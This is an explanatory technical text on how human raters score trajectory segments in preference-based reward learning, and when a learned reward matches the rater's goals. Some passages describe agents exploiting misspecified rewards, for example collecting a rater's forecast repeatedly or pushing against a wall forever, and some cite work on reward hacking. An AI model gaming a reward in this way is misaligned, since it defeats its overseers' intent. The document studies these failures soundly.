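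## What raters score when they compare trajectories

Developers have to assume a rule for how a rater arrives at her answers, because without one, any values could fit those answers. Most use the logistic rule but disagree about what score to put into it. Researchers have proposed four main formulas for the score, which differ in how much of the rater's world model they include.

### Four formulas

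Take a segment that starts in state $s_0$, includes the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ and ends in state $s_T$. The most common score is its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it:

$$S_{\text{partial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Christiano and colleagues used this score, and so do most later systems. It does not depend on the rater's beliefs about the dynamics or the future, although a rater who misperceives the segment would add up the wrong rewards.

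Knox and colleagues proposed that raters judge decisions instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state if the agent acts as well as possible from there on, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ first and acting as well as possible afterwards. The *optimal advantage* $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The score is the sum

$$S_{\text{advantage}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

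and *regret* is the negative of this sum. A rater can't work it out from rewards alone. To judge an action she must have a view of where it leads and what the agent could do from there, so her beliefs about the dynamics enter at every step. The formula also has her judge each action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards.

The *bootstrapped return*, from Marklund and Van Roy, is the partial return plus the value that the rater gives to the last state:

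$$S_{\text{bootstrapped}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Ann scored her segments in the corridor this way. Her beliefs affect the scores only through $V(s_T)$, and $V$ can be any function. She may be wrong about the dynamics, expect a clumsy agent, or both. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula.

Dandekar and colleagues keep the idea of judging decisions but drop the perfect agent. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the rater expects the agent to follow after training. Their score is

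$$S_{\text{expected}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t A^{\hat\pi}(s_t, a_t), \qquad A^{\hat\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\hat\pi}(s,a) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)$$

where both values assume that the agent follows $\hat\pi$ after the action in question. In their example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that never swerves and worse for one that sometimes does, so a rater's choice between them depends on how well she thinks the car will drive. *SP3O* (2026) takes a position between partial return and regret, in which raters extrapolate from the segments they watch to later states and actions.

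### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy compare the formulas on the larger grid that the five-cell corridor is based on. Their rater wants the robot to be quick, so this example gives a reward of −1 for each move and +10 for reaching the treasure in cell 5, with no discounting. The robot starts in cell 2. In segment A it moves left once, to cell 1. In segment B it moves right twice, to cell 4.

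Ann believes, as before, that the edges wrap around. Cara wants exactly what Ann wants but knows about the wall. If the robot takes the shortest route, the cells have these values:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (edges wrap around) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Cara (wall) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The four formulas then give the following scores. In the last row, both women expect the robot always to move right.

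| Score | Ann: A | Ann: B | Cara: A | Cara: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Summed optimal advantage | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Advantage, expecting "always right" | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If the women score the segments by partial return, both prefer A, because A is shorter and neither segment reaches the treasure. That is an odd prediction for Cara, who thinks A takes the robot into a dead end. Under either optimal advantage or bootstrapped return, Ann prefers A and Cara prefers B. For Ann, A leads by 1 under all three scores, so her answer to this question would not show which one she uses. If Cara chose B, her answer would count against partial return.

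The last row shows that a belief about the agent can matter as much as a belief about the world. Ann still thinks the edges wrap around, but she doesn't expect the robot to take advantage of it, so moving left looks like a waste of time to her and she agrees with Cara. Such a belief can also change the strength of a preference. Suppose Cara expects the robot to stay put half the time and otherwise move right. She then expects it to need two moves per cell on average, so A scores −3 and B scores 2. Her preference for B grows from 2 points to 5 because the robot does better in B than she expects.

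Optimal advantage and bootstrapped return agree here because both segments start in the same cell. When each action has only one possible result, the sum of the advantages is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state, and that value is the same for both segments. The formulas can disagree when the segments start in different cells. Suppose Cara sees the robot move from cell 4 back to cell 3 in one segment and from cell 1 to cell 2 in another. The first segment scores 7 by bootstrapped return and the second scores 6, because the robot ends closer to the treasure in the first. The segments score −2 and 0 by optimal advantage, because only the second move is toward the treasure.

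Judging decisions and judging by bootstrapped return can also give different results when outcomes depend on chance. Someone who judges decisions will disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even if it wins, while someone who judges by bootstrapped return will approve of buying a ticket that wins. However, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the models Knox and colleagues consider are equivalent for complete trajectories that begin and end in the same states, if chance plays no part.

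### What the developer has to know

Partial return is the least demanding option for the developer, who needs no information about the rater's beliefs. But if raters score this way and only compare segments of equal length, their choices can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward, because it would raise both scores equally. The constant can change which behaviour is best. In the corridor, adding 2 would turn the penalty of 1 per move into a gain of 1, and the robot would then do best by never reaching the treasure. Knox and colleagues show that this can happen in any task whose length depends on what the agent does. Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result relied on comparisons with an empty segment, which would reveal the constant.

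Even if a rater never makes mistakes, ranking outcomes by partial return can also fail to show whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to end in a loss of 10 or a win, and a safe action gives 0. She ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11. If she judged decisions instead, her answers would distinguish the two cases, because she would approve of the gamble at 11 and disapprove of it at 9, however it turned out.

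Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, a developer with unlimited comparisons scored by regret can find a reward function with the same best policies as the rater's own, even if the rater's answers contain no noise. The segments with zero regret are those made up entirely of best actions. They rank highest, so the developer can tell from the ranking which actions are best in each state.

The proof requires the developer to calculate regret with the same dynamics as the rater. Ann's case shows what happens otherwise. She believes moving left is the best action in cells 1 and 2, so its advantage is 0. Moving right has an advantage of −2 in cell 1 and −1 in cell 2. A developer who knows about the wall, and assumes that Ann does too, must find rewards that make pushing against the wall a best action, and the advantages themselves are such rewards. With them, a robot that pushes against the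 wall forever gets 0, while one that leaves for the treasure gets −3. So the robot stays, and Ann actually loses 1 per move. Marklund and Van Roy describe the same failure in their grid. The failure comes from how Ann scores, so changing the formula used for learning would not prevent it. A developer who fitted partial or bootstrapped returns to these choices could arrive at the same rewards.

If she instead scores by bootstrapped return, the developer doesn't have to know her beliefs in advance, because he can estimate $r$ and $V$ together. Under certain conditions, the $r$ he finds agrees with her goals even though her $V$ is wrong. With Dandekar and colleagues' formula, he needs to know both the dynamics she believes in and the policy she expects, so it matters which formula describes real people.

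### Whether raters look beyond the segment

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with people recruited online. The participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, and some cells held a coin worth 1 dollar or a roadblock that cost 1. After practising, they compared pairs of three-move segments. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants because of their answers to a comprehension survey and another 35 for preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

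The participants had been taught the rewards, so the researchers could calculate every segment's score and check which formula predicted the choices better. They compared the formulas by their average penalty, $-\ln \hat p$, on answers they had not used for fitting, where $\hat p$ is the probability a formula gave to the choice the participant made. The last column converts the average penalty back into a typical value of $\hat p$.

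| Score | Average penalty | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (even odds) | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Free weights on start value, partial return and end value | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicted better than partial return, though neither predicted well. (Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the predictions.) The bottom row is the most informative, because there Knox and colleagues fitted the weights people put on the value of the starting state, the rewards along the way and the value of the final state. Scaled so that the rewards have a weight of 1, the fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. They would be 0, 1 and 0 for partial return; −1, 1 and 1 for regret; and 0, 1 and 1 for bootstrapped return with correct values. So these people cared about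 where the van ended up almost as much as about the rewards it collected on the way, and the weight they put on the starting state was about halfway between those for regret and bootstrapped return.

This is good evidence that people look ahead, at least in a game like this, but little evidence of how they score trajectories when their beliefs are wrong. The participants had learned the rules and passed a test on them, so few probably had a false belief like Ann's about the wall. The researchers also chose many of the pairs because partial return and regret ranked them differently, so the gap between the two measures could be smaller in ordinary data.

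The choice of formula also affected the policies learned from people's answers. On a first batch of 1,437 comparisons, learning with partial return produced a policy much worse than moving at random, while learning with regret produced a nearly perfect one. Once the researchers added segments in which the game ended early, both formulas did well on the full data. The early endings reveal the constant that equal-length comparisons cannot determine. Much of the initial failure therefore came from that gap in the data, so it is weaker evidence about how people think than it might seem.

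In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game again to test whether they could change the formula that people use. When the screen displayed each segment's partial return or its regret, people's choices moved towards the displayed quantity (p < 0.01, with about 40 people in each group). Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also moved their choices towards it (ten people in each group).

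In one experiment, people learned a formula in the delivery game and then compared segments from a different game. Untrained participants' choices already leaned towards regret. Training in partial return moved people's choices towards it, but partial return still described those choices less well than regret described the choices of untrained participants.

Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers towards partial return (p < 0.05, with nine people in each group). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging paths in roughly that way.

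In the original game a move always had the same result, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues couldn't tell whether people judged the decision or the outcome. They added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, and tried again with ten people per group. One question was meant to make people judge decisions and another to make them judge outcomes, but neither moved answers significantly in the intended direction. The question about outcomes, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved them towards regret instead (p < 0.05). The researchers left bootstrapped return with possibly mistaken values to future work, so their experiments do not test the feature that would help most with a rater like Ann.

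A small robotics study also provides evidence against partial return, but the evidence is less clear. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated segments of a robot's movement, each with its total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total. The paper attributes this to the fact that a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. If so, the volunteers may still have been adding up rewards, but including a reward for graceful movement that the study's reward formula lacked.

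### What raters expect of the agent

None of these experiments varied what people believed about the agent, but Dandekar and colleagues did in the driving study mentioned earlier. One group watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

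The researchers checked that the videos had changed people's beliefs by asking them which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4 then rated the written answers from 1 to 10 for how safe the car sounded. Answers from people who had seen the crash received lower ratings.

The study began with 259 participants. The researchers kept only those who strongly preferred normal driving both to a crash and to running a red light, and who reported extreme confidence in both answers. Of the 146 who remained, 46 had seen the good video, 50 the bad one and 50 neither. The researchers randomly dropped four people from each of the larger groups so that all three had 46. For each person, they then averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence.

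A test across all three groups found a difference (p = 0.033). Comparing the groups in pairs, with a correction for making several comparisons, gave these results:

| Groups compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Bad video and good video | 0.015 |
| Bad video and no video | 0.229 |
| Good video and no video | 0.847 |

The effect size between the two video groups was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would have given the more cautious answers roughly two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the study doesn't show whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them less so, or both.

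The restriction to confident answers is a weakness. Dandekar and colleagues argue that low confidence in online studies often means that people have stopped paying attention, and note that their statistical correction is strict. But people reported their confidence after watching the videos. If a crash makes someone less sure that overtaking is a good idea, the filter removes that answer from one group and may keep the corresponding answer in the other. The filter on participants, which excluded 113 people, has a similar problem. Random assignment protects the comparison only if the videos did not affect which people and answers passed the filters.

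Seeing a crash could change people's choices in more than one way. They might conclude that this car drives badly, which is a belief about the agent. They might also be shaken and care more about safety for a while, which is closer to a change in values. The written answers support the first explanation, because the question was about the car's skills, but they don't rule out the second. Another group that watched a crash involving an unrelated car would have helped to separate the two.

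### The cost of misjudging the agent

If raters do take the agent's abilities into account, it is not obvious which abilities they should assume. Dandekar and colleagues call a rater's belief about those abilities ideal if, for a fixed set of trajectory pairs, it would lead her to give labels that train the best agent any labels could produce. If the agent can carry out any policy and learns from unlimited comparisons without noise, the rater should assume that it will act perfectly, but if the agent has limits, she may do better to allow for them.

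Their main theorem limits the damage from a mistaken belief. Suppose that the rater's value $Q^{\hat\pi}(s,a)$ for one action in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$. Let $J^*$ be the expected return of the agent trained with the ideal belief, and $J_\delta$ that of the agent trained with hers. Then

$$J_\delta \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The mistake matters only if it makes the wrong action look best in that state. An error of $\delta$ can do that only if the wrong action is worse than the right one by at most $\delta$, so the agent loses at most $\delta$ each time it visits the state. At worst, it is there at every step and loses $\delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 2 points could make the agent lose up to 20.

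The theorem assumes that raters compare single steps without noise, and that the agent stores a separate action for each state and obeys every preference. If the rater makes several mistakes, the largest one replaces $\delta$. A more precise version weights each mistake by how often the agent visits the state it concerns, so mistakes about rarely visited states matter little. Another version allows for noisy answers, but its bound also depends on how much is at stake in the state concerned. None of these versions covers neural networks, in which changing the agent's behaviour in one state can affect its behaviour in others.

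The argument also has a weak point, because it treats the values in the ideal belief as the values that actions really have for the trained agent, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Without noise, a rater who thinks one action is better by 1 point gives the same labels as a rater who thinks it is better by 100. Both beliefs could count as ideal, but they differ greatly on how much worse the wrong action is.

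Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation on a 7-by-7 grid. The goal gave a reward of 200, and two cliff cells on the direct line between the start and the goal gave −200 each. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time. A simulated rater assumed a value for this fraction, which could be wrong, and labelled pairs drawn from 100 random trajectories. The table gives the average return of the agent trained on those labels, with the best result in each column in bold.

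| Error rate the rater assumes | Agent errs 0% | Agent errs 10% | Agent errs 30% | Agent errs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

In three of the four columns, the agent did best when the rater assumed the correct error rate. When the agent erred 30 or 50 per cent of the time, a rater who assumed it never erred steered it too close to the cliffs. The exception is the 10 per cent column, where the agent earned 1.47 when the rater assumed the correct rate, less than half of what it earned when the rater assumed it never erred.

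Returns also don't fall steadily as the rater's belief gets further from the truth. With a perfect agent, assuming an error rate of 50 per cent worked better than assuming 30. With an agent that erred half the time, assuming 10 per cent was worse than assuming none. Averaged over the four columns, the return would be −0.42 for a rater who always knew the true error rate and −0.37 for one who always assumed a perfect agent, which is practically the same. The simulation shows that misjudging the agent can hurt returns, but it gives little reason to think that a more accurate belief always improves them.

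Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the agent's known limits and showing them recordings of its current behaviour as training goes on. They add that the recordings should be representative, because a developer could use the same method to steer raters towards the answers he wanted by hiding the agent's failures. The recordings would also help a developer infer values, because he would have a better idea of which policy the raters expect, and their formula requires him to know it.

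## When a bootstrapped-return model recovers the rater's values

If a rater scores segments by bootstrapped return, a developer can estimate the rater's rewards and forecast together. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem shows that, under two axioms, the estimated reward function agrees with the rater's goals, however wrong the forecast is.

### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem connects what a rater wants in the long run with how she compares short segments of behaviour. Her long-run goals are preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over endless trajectories. Running a policy in an environment produces a lottery. Nobody can watch an endless trajectory, so a developer can ask her to compare only segments. Write $\ell \succeq \ell'$ if the rater likes lottery $\ell$ at least as much as $\ell'$, and $h \succeq_\partial h'$ if she likes segment $h$ at least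 as much as $h'$.

The first axiom is that some reward function $r$ expresses her preferences between lotteries:

$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\ell'}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\right) \ge 0$$

The rater prefers the lottery with the higher expected total discounted reward, in the limit as the discounting goes to zero. A higher average reward per step therefore outweighs any finite gain.

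The second axiom connects clips to lotteries. There must be a policy $\pi$ and transition dynamics $P$ such that, for all segments $h$ and $h'$,

$$h \succeq_\partial h' \iff \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h) \succeq \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h')$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h)$ is the lottery that begins with $h$ and continues according to $\pi$ and $P$. The rater imagines how each clip would continue and picks the clip she prefers when it is taken together with its continuation. The continuations she imagines may be false, but she must use the same $\pi$ and $P$ for every clip. The long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state under $\pi$ and $P$ must also not depend on where the clip ended.

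The theorem has two conclusions:

1. Some pair $(r, V)$ expresses her preferences between segments, meaning that she prefers whichever segment has the higher bootstrapped return $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$.
2. If any pair $(r, V)$ expresses those preferences, then its $r$ also expresses her preferences between lotteries.

The developer therefore needs only a pair $(r, V)$ that explains all the rater's choices. He can then discard $V$, which contains her mistakes about the future, and train the agent on $r$ in the real environment.

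### Why false beliefs change only a constant

An endless trajectory usually has an infinite total reward, so the proof measures rewards against an average. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the future that the rater imagines. Define the relative reward as $\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \bar r$, and let $V(s)$ be the total relative reward she expects from state $s$ onwards. A segment together with its imagined continuation is then worth

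$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tilde r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

to her, which gives the first conclusion.

Her beliefs can give $V$ very different shapes, but they affect $\tilde r$ only through the single number $\bar r$. Because the imagined future eventually stops depending on its starting point, $\bar r$ is the same for every segment. Subtracting the same amount from every step of every endless trajectory does not change which trajectories she prefers, so $\tilde r$ represents the same goals as $r$.

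Her choices also determine the reward function, up to its unit and an added constant. When segments all end in the same state, their forecasts are equal and cancel, so her choices between one-step segments rank the rewards of the steps. Her choices between longer segments show how far apart those rewards are. Suppose the worst step is worth 0, the best is worth 1 and another is worth 0.3. She will prefer 100 repetitions of that other step to a mixture of 29 best steps and 71 worst ones, but not to a mixture of 31 and 69. Any reward function that fits must therefore place the step between 0.29 and 0.31 on this scale, and longer segments narrow the range further. If she follows the logistic rule, short segments are enough, because the size of each gap can be calculated from her choice probabilities.

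The constant is harmless when trajectories never end, but in a task that ends, like the corridor, it can make the robot avoid the treasure. The developer can prevent this by modelling the end as a "finished" state and adding the constant there too, so that the robot gains nothing by delaying.

### A simulation with two raters

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid. Two simulated raters both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so each gave that cell a reward of 1 and every other cell 0. Both expected the robot to get closer to the goal with 90 per cent probability at each step and otherwise to stay put. But one knew that the robot could not pass through the walls, while the other believed, like Ann, that a robot leaving on one side would reappear on the other.

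The disagreement changes their forecasts a lot. Both expect the robot to reach the goal and stay there, so the average reward is 1 and each step spent elsewhere has a relative reward of −1. From the bottom left corner, the rater who knows about the walls counts eight moves to the goal. At 90 per cent progress per step, she expects them to take $8/0.9$ steps, so she values the corner at about −8.9. The other rater counts only two moves and values it at about −2.2.

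The raters compared short random walks and chose between them by the logistic rule, with bootstrapped return as the score. The learning program estimated a reward and a value for each cell. To make the problem harder in the first experiment, the researchers removed pairs in which both walks ended in the same cell. The program recovered the reward function the raters shared from either rater's choices, and needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root-mean-square error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

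That is slow for a grid with 25 rewards and 25 values to learn. An error of 0.1 is not especially small either, since giving every cell a reward of 0 would produce an error of only $\sqrt{1/25} = 0.2$. Christiano and colleagues trained a robot to backflip with only 900 comparisons, although they did not try to separate the raters' rewards from their forecasts. The simulated raters also chose by exactly the rule the program assumed, so the experiment shows that the estimation can work with ordinary short clips but gives no evidence that people choose this way.

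Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the first rater's values by 2, 4 or 8. This follows from the logistic rule. If the forecast for one clip is 8 points higher, she picks it 99.97 per cent of the time, and an additional point of reward raises this only to 99.99 per cent. The developer would need thousands of repetitions to notice the difference. If the forecasts are equal, the same point of reward raises her chance of picking the clip from 50 to 73 per cent.

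Marklund and Van Roy therefore also tried pairs of walks that ended in the same cell. The two values of $V(s_T)$ cancel in such a pair, so her choice depends only on the rewards inside the walks. Using these pairs sped up learning, especially when the values were large. They credit Knox and colleagues with noticing the cancellation earlier.

With matched endings, the developer does not have to model the rater's forecast. But they are hard to arrange in a game like chess, where two different lines of play seldom reach the same position. The developer can instead let every trajectory run until the task is over, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does with simulated raters. The same paper notes that it is harder to work out which steps led to a preference when the rater compares full trajectories.

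### When the developer assumes the wrong score

The developer may be wrong about how raters score segments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that nobody can realistically remove every error from a model of human behaviour, so we need to know which errors are tolerable. Marklund and Van Roy examine this for three of the scoring formulas. For each way a rater might choose, the table shows whether unlimited data would lead each learning model to a reward function that agrees with her goals. All the results assume that the developer knows the true dynamics.

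| How the rater scores segments | Developer assumes partial return | Developer assumes advantage | Developer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, with true beliefs about the dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with false beliefs about the dynamics | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped-return model can handle a rater who only adds up rewards, because partial return is the special case in which $V$ is 0 everywhere. Such a rater violates the second axiom, since no consistent forecast would give every state the same value when some are more rewarding than others. Marklund and Van Roy address this by adding a fictitious state in which nothing has any value and supposing that the rater imagines the agent going there as soon as the clip ends.

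The advantage model fails with the same rater. The paper's example has a good state and a bad state. In the good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and moving to the bad state gives zero. Every action in the bad state gives a reward of −1. A rater who compares single steps by partial return slightly prefers moving. A developer who assumes the rater is judging decisions concludes that moving is the better decision, and the agent moves to the bad state.

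A developer who assumes partial return can infer the wrong rewards if the rater uses bootstrapped return, even if her forecasts are correct. Suppose action $a$ has reward 0 and action $a'$ has reward 0.5. The developer often shows her a clip in which $a$ leads to a state she values at 1, next to a clip in which $a'$ leads to a state she values at −1. She scores the first clip 1 and the second −0.5, so she usually picks the first, and the developer concludes that $a$ has the higher reward. With a different selection of clips, he could have concluded the opposite.

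No model works in the third row, which is Ann's case in the corridor where each move has a reward of $-1$ and the treasure adds 10. When the robot pushes against the wall in cell 1, Ann thinks this takes it to the treasure. She gives the action an advantage of $9 + 0 - 9 = 0$, which is the reward she imagines plus the value of the place she imagines the robot reaching, minus the value of cell 1. With the actual reward and the robot's actual position, the advantage would be $-1 + 9 - 9 = -1$. Her answer is based on the result she imagined instead of the one in the recording, and a separate value for the last state cannot correct that. The theorem therefore protects against her mistakes only if she judges where the robot actually went and is wrong only about what comes next.

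### Testing the premises

The theorem assumes that the rater correctly sees the states that determine her reward. If a chess rater overlooks the loss of the agent's queen, she adds up rewards for a position with the queen still on the board, while the developer enters the actual position into the formula. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that they do not deal with raters who see only part of what happened.

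The requirement that imagined futures forget their starting point can hold even when the outcome of a clip is permanent. A won chess game stays won and a lost one stays lost, but the requirement is met if both lead to the same "finished" state, where no more rewards arrive. The difficulty comes from permanent effects on later rewards. Suppose the agent breaks a piano that the rater would have enjoyed every day from then on. Without a discount, the loss is infinite. If the developer assigns any finite value to the state with the broken piano, a long enough run of small rewards within a clip would make up for the loss. The first axiom implies that the rater would never accept that exchange, so no finite $V$ can represent her preferences.

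The axiom that she uses the same forecast for every clip is more doubtful. Two clips may end with a car at the same spot on the road, after it swerved in one and drove smoothly in the other. She may reasonably expect more trouble from the car that swerved. Dandekar and colleagues' driving study suggests that people do consider how they have seen a car behave. If the developer lets the forecast depend only on the last state, he will attribute her doubts about the car to a dislike of swerving. If he lets it depend on the whole clip, he can make any reward function fit by choosing a forecast that makes up the difference between the rewards and her score. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling raters who revise their beliefs about the dynamics as they watch, but leave this to future work.

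The comparisons must also be varied enough. The theorem covers every finite sequence of states and actions, including ones the environment cannot produce. Its proof uses one-step segments from every state to a single chosen state, as if a robot in cell 5 could jump to cell 1. Recordings of a real agent contain no such jumps. The simulation did not need them, but its rewards depended only on the cell, which left fewer possibilities to rule out.

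Clips of a single step can't separate the reward from the forecast if each action has only one possible result and the reward can depend on the action. A clip's score is $r(s,a) + V(s')$, and $s$ and $a$ determine $s'$, so the developer could add $V(s')$ to the reward, set the forecast to 0, and fit every comparison equally well. He could separate the two by also showing still pictures. A picture of $s'$ scores $V(s')$, and subtracting that from the clip's score gives the reward for the step.

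### Comparisons that start in the same state

The clip and the picture end in the same state but start in different ones. Developers often compare segments that start in the same state and end in different ones. A short calculation shows what they lose by doing this if the reward may depend on the whole transition from $s$ to $s'$.

Suppose a rater scores segments by bootstrapped return:

$$S(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + V(s_T)$$

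Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state. Add the change in $\Phi$ to the reward for each step and subtract $\Phi$ from the forecast:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$$

Within a segment, each state between the first and the last contributes $\Phi$ once when the agent arrives and $-\Phi$ once when it leaves. Only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

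The new score is therefore

$$S'(h) = S(h) + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) - \Phi(s_T) = S(h) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If two segments start in the same state, both scores change by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. The rater's choice probabilities are therefore identical under $(r,V)$ and $(r',V')$, and we cannot distinguish the two pairs however many such comparisons we collect.

Now set $\Phi = V$. The forecast $V'$ becomes 0 everywhere, and the reward becomes

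$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + V(s') - V(s)$$

This is the kind of pure reward model that most developers fit, and it perfectly explains every choice between segments with a common start. But it contains the rater's whole forecast, including any mistakes. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action does not necessarily help. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the state and action determine the next state in a deterministic environment, so a reward that depends only on them can still include $\Phi(s')$.

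The change from $r$ to $r'$ is potential shaping, the same trade that could hide Ann's false belief about cell 1. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it as a safe way to give a learning agent extra guidance. They proved that it leaves the best policies unchanged, and that any other added reward for transitions may change them unless one knows more about the environment. An agent that walks in a loop ends with the same $\Phi$ it started with, so it can't profit from going round. (With a discount factor, the added reward is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and the terms cancel in the same way.)

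Ann's forecast is harmless in this form. Her values for cells 1 to 4 are 9, 8, 8 and 9, and the treasure cell has a value of 0 because the episode ends there. The shaped rewards for the moves that matter are:

| Real move | Ann's reward | Shaped reward with her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 to cell 1 | −1 | $-1 + 9 - 8 = 0$ |
| Push against the wall in cell 1 | −1 | $-1 + 9 - 9 = -1$ |
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | −1 | $-1 + 8 - 9 = -2$ |
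| Cell 2 to cell 3 | −1 | $-1 + 8 - 8 = -1$ |
| Cell 3 to cell 4 | −1 | $-1 + 9 - 8 = 0$ |
| Cell 4 to the treasure | 9 | $9 + 0 - 9 = 0$ |

Moving left from cell 2 now looks better than moving right, which matches what Ann believes. But a robot that goes left is penalised for leaving cell 1 again, and it still loses 1 each time it pushes against the wall. Walking straight to the treasure from cell 2 gives a total of −1, while the detour through cell 1 gives −3, so the best policy is still to go right.

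The cancellation requires the model to subtract the forecast when the agent leaves a state, but comparisons with a common start may not enforce this. If both clips in a pair are single steps from the same state, $V(s_0)$ is the same for both, so the data fit just as well without the subtraction. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves a result of this kind for raters who choose by bootstrapped return between single steps from a common state, where a chain of such comparisons connects all the states. If the developer fits a reward for each state by partial return, the fitted reward is the value function, up to a constant. An agent can then collect the forecast repeatedly by staying where the rater expects good things to follow.

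Comparing clips with different starts reveals $\Phi(s_0)$, but less clearly if raters also consider where a clip began. Suppose they subtract a share $w$ of the starting state's value from the score. Repeating the calculation with this extra term gives

$$S'(h) = S(h) - (1-w)\,\Phi(s_0)$$

At $w = 1$, the score is a form of regret, and the shaping never affects it, whichever clips the developer uses. At $w = 0.53$, the weight that Knox and colleagues fitted to their participants' choices, slightly less than half of the signal remains. Marklund and Van Roy mention that their model could include a separate quantity for the starting state. That would cover more kinds of raters, but if that quantity is unrestricted, it can absorb $\Phi(s_0)$, and then even clips with different starting states can't separate rewards from forecasts.

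### Two answers to one prompt

In comparisons between a language model's answers, both answers almost always start from the same prompt. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) describes the usual setting. The state is all the text so far, starting with the prompt, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. Each answer ends in a terminal state, after which there are no more rewards. The transitions are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

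If the task ends with the answer, the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a prompt asks for a poem and the rater cares only about the finished poem. $\Phi$ must be 0 at the end, but it can take any value for an unfinished poem. $\Phi$ changes how the model divides the credit among the words, but it lowers the total for every complete answer by the same amount, $\Phi$ of the prompt, so the best poem remains the best. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that adding a constant that depends only on the prompt to the rewards of two whole answers leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The credit for individual words can still affect training in practice. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) notes that labels on complete answers do not model preferences between partial ones.

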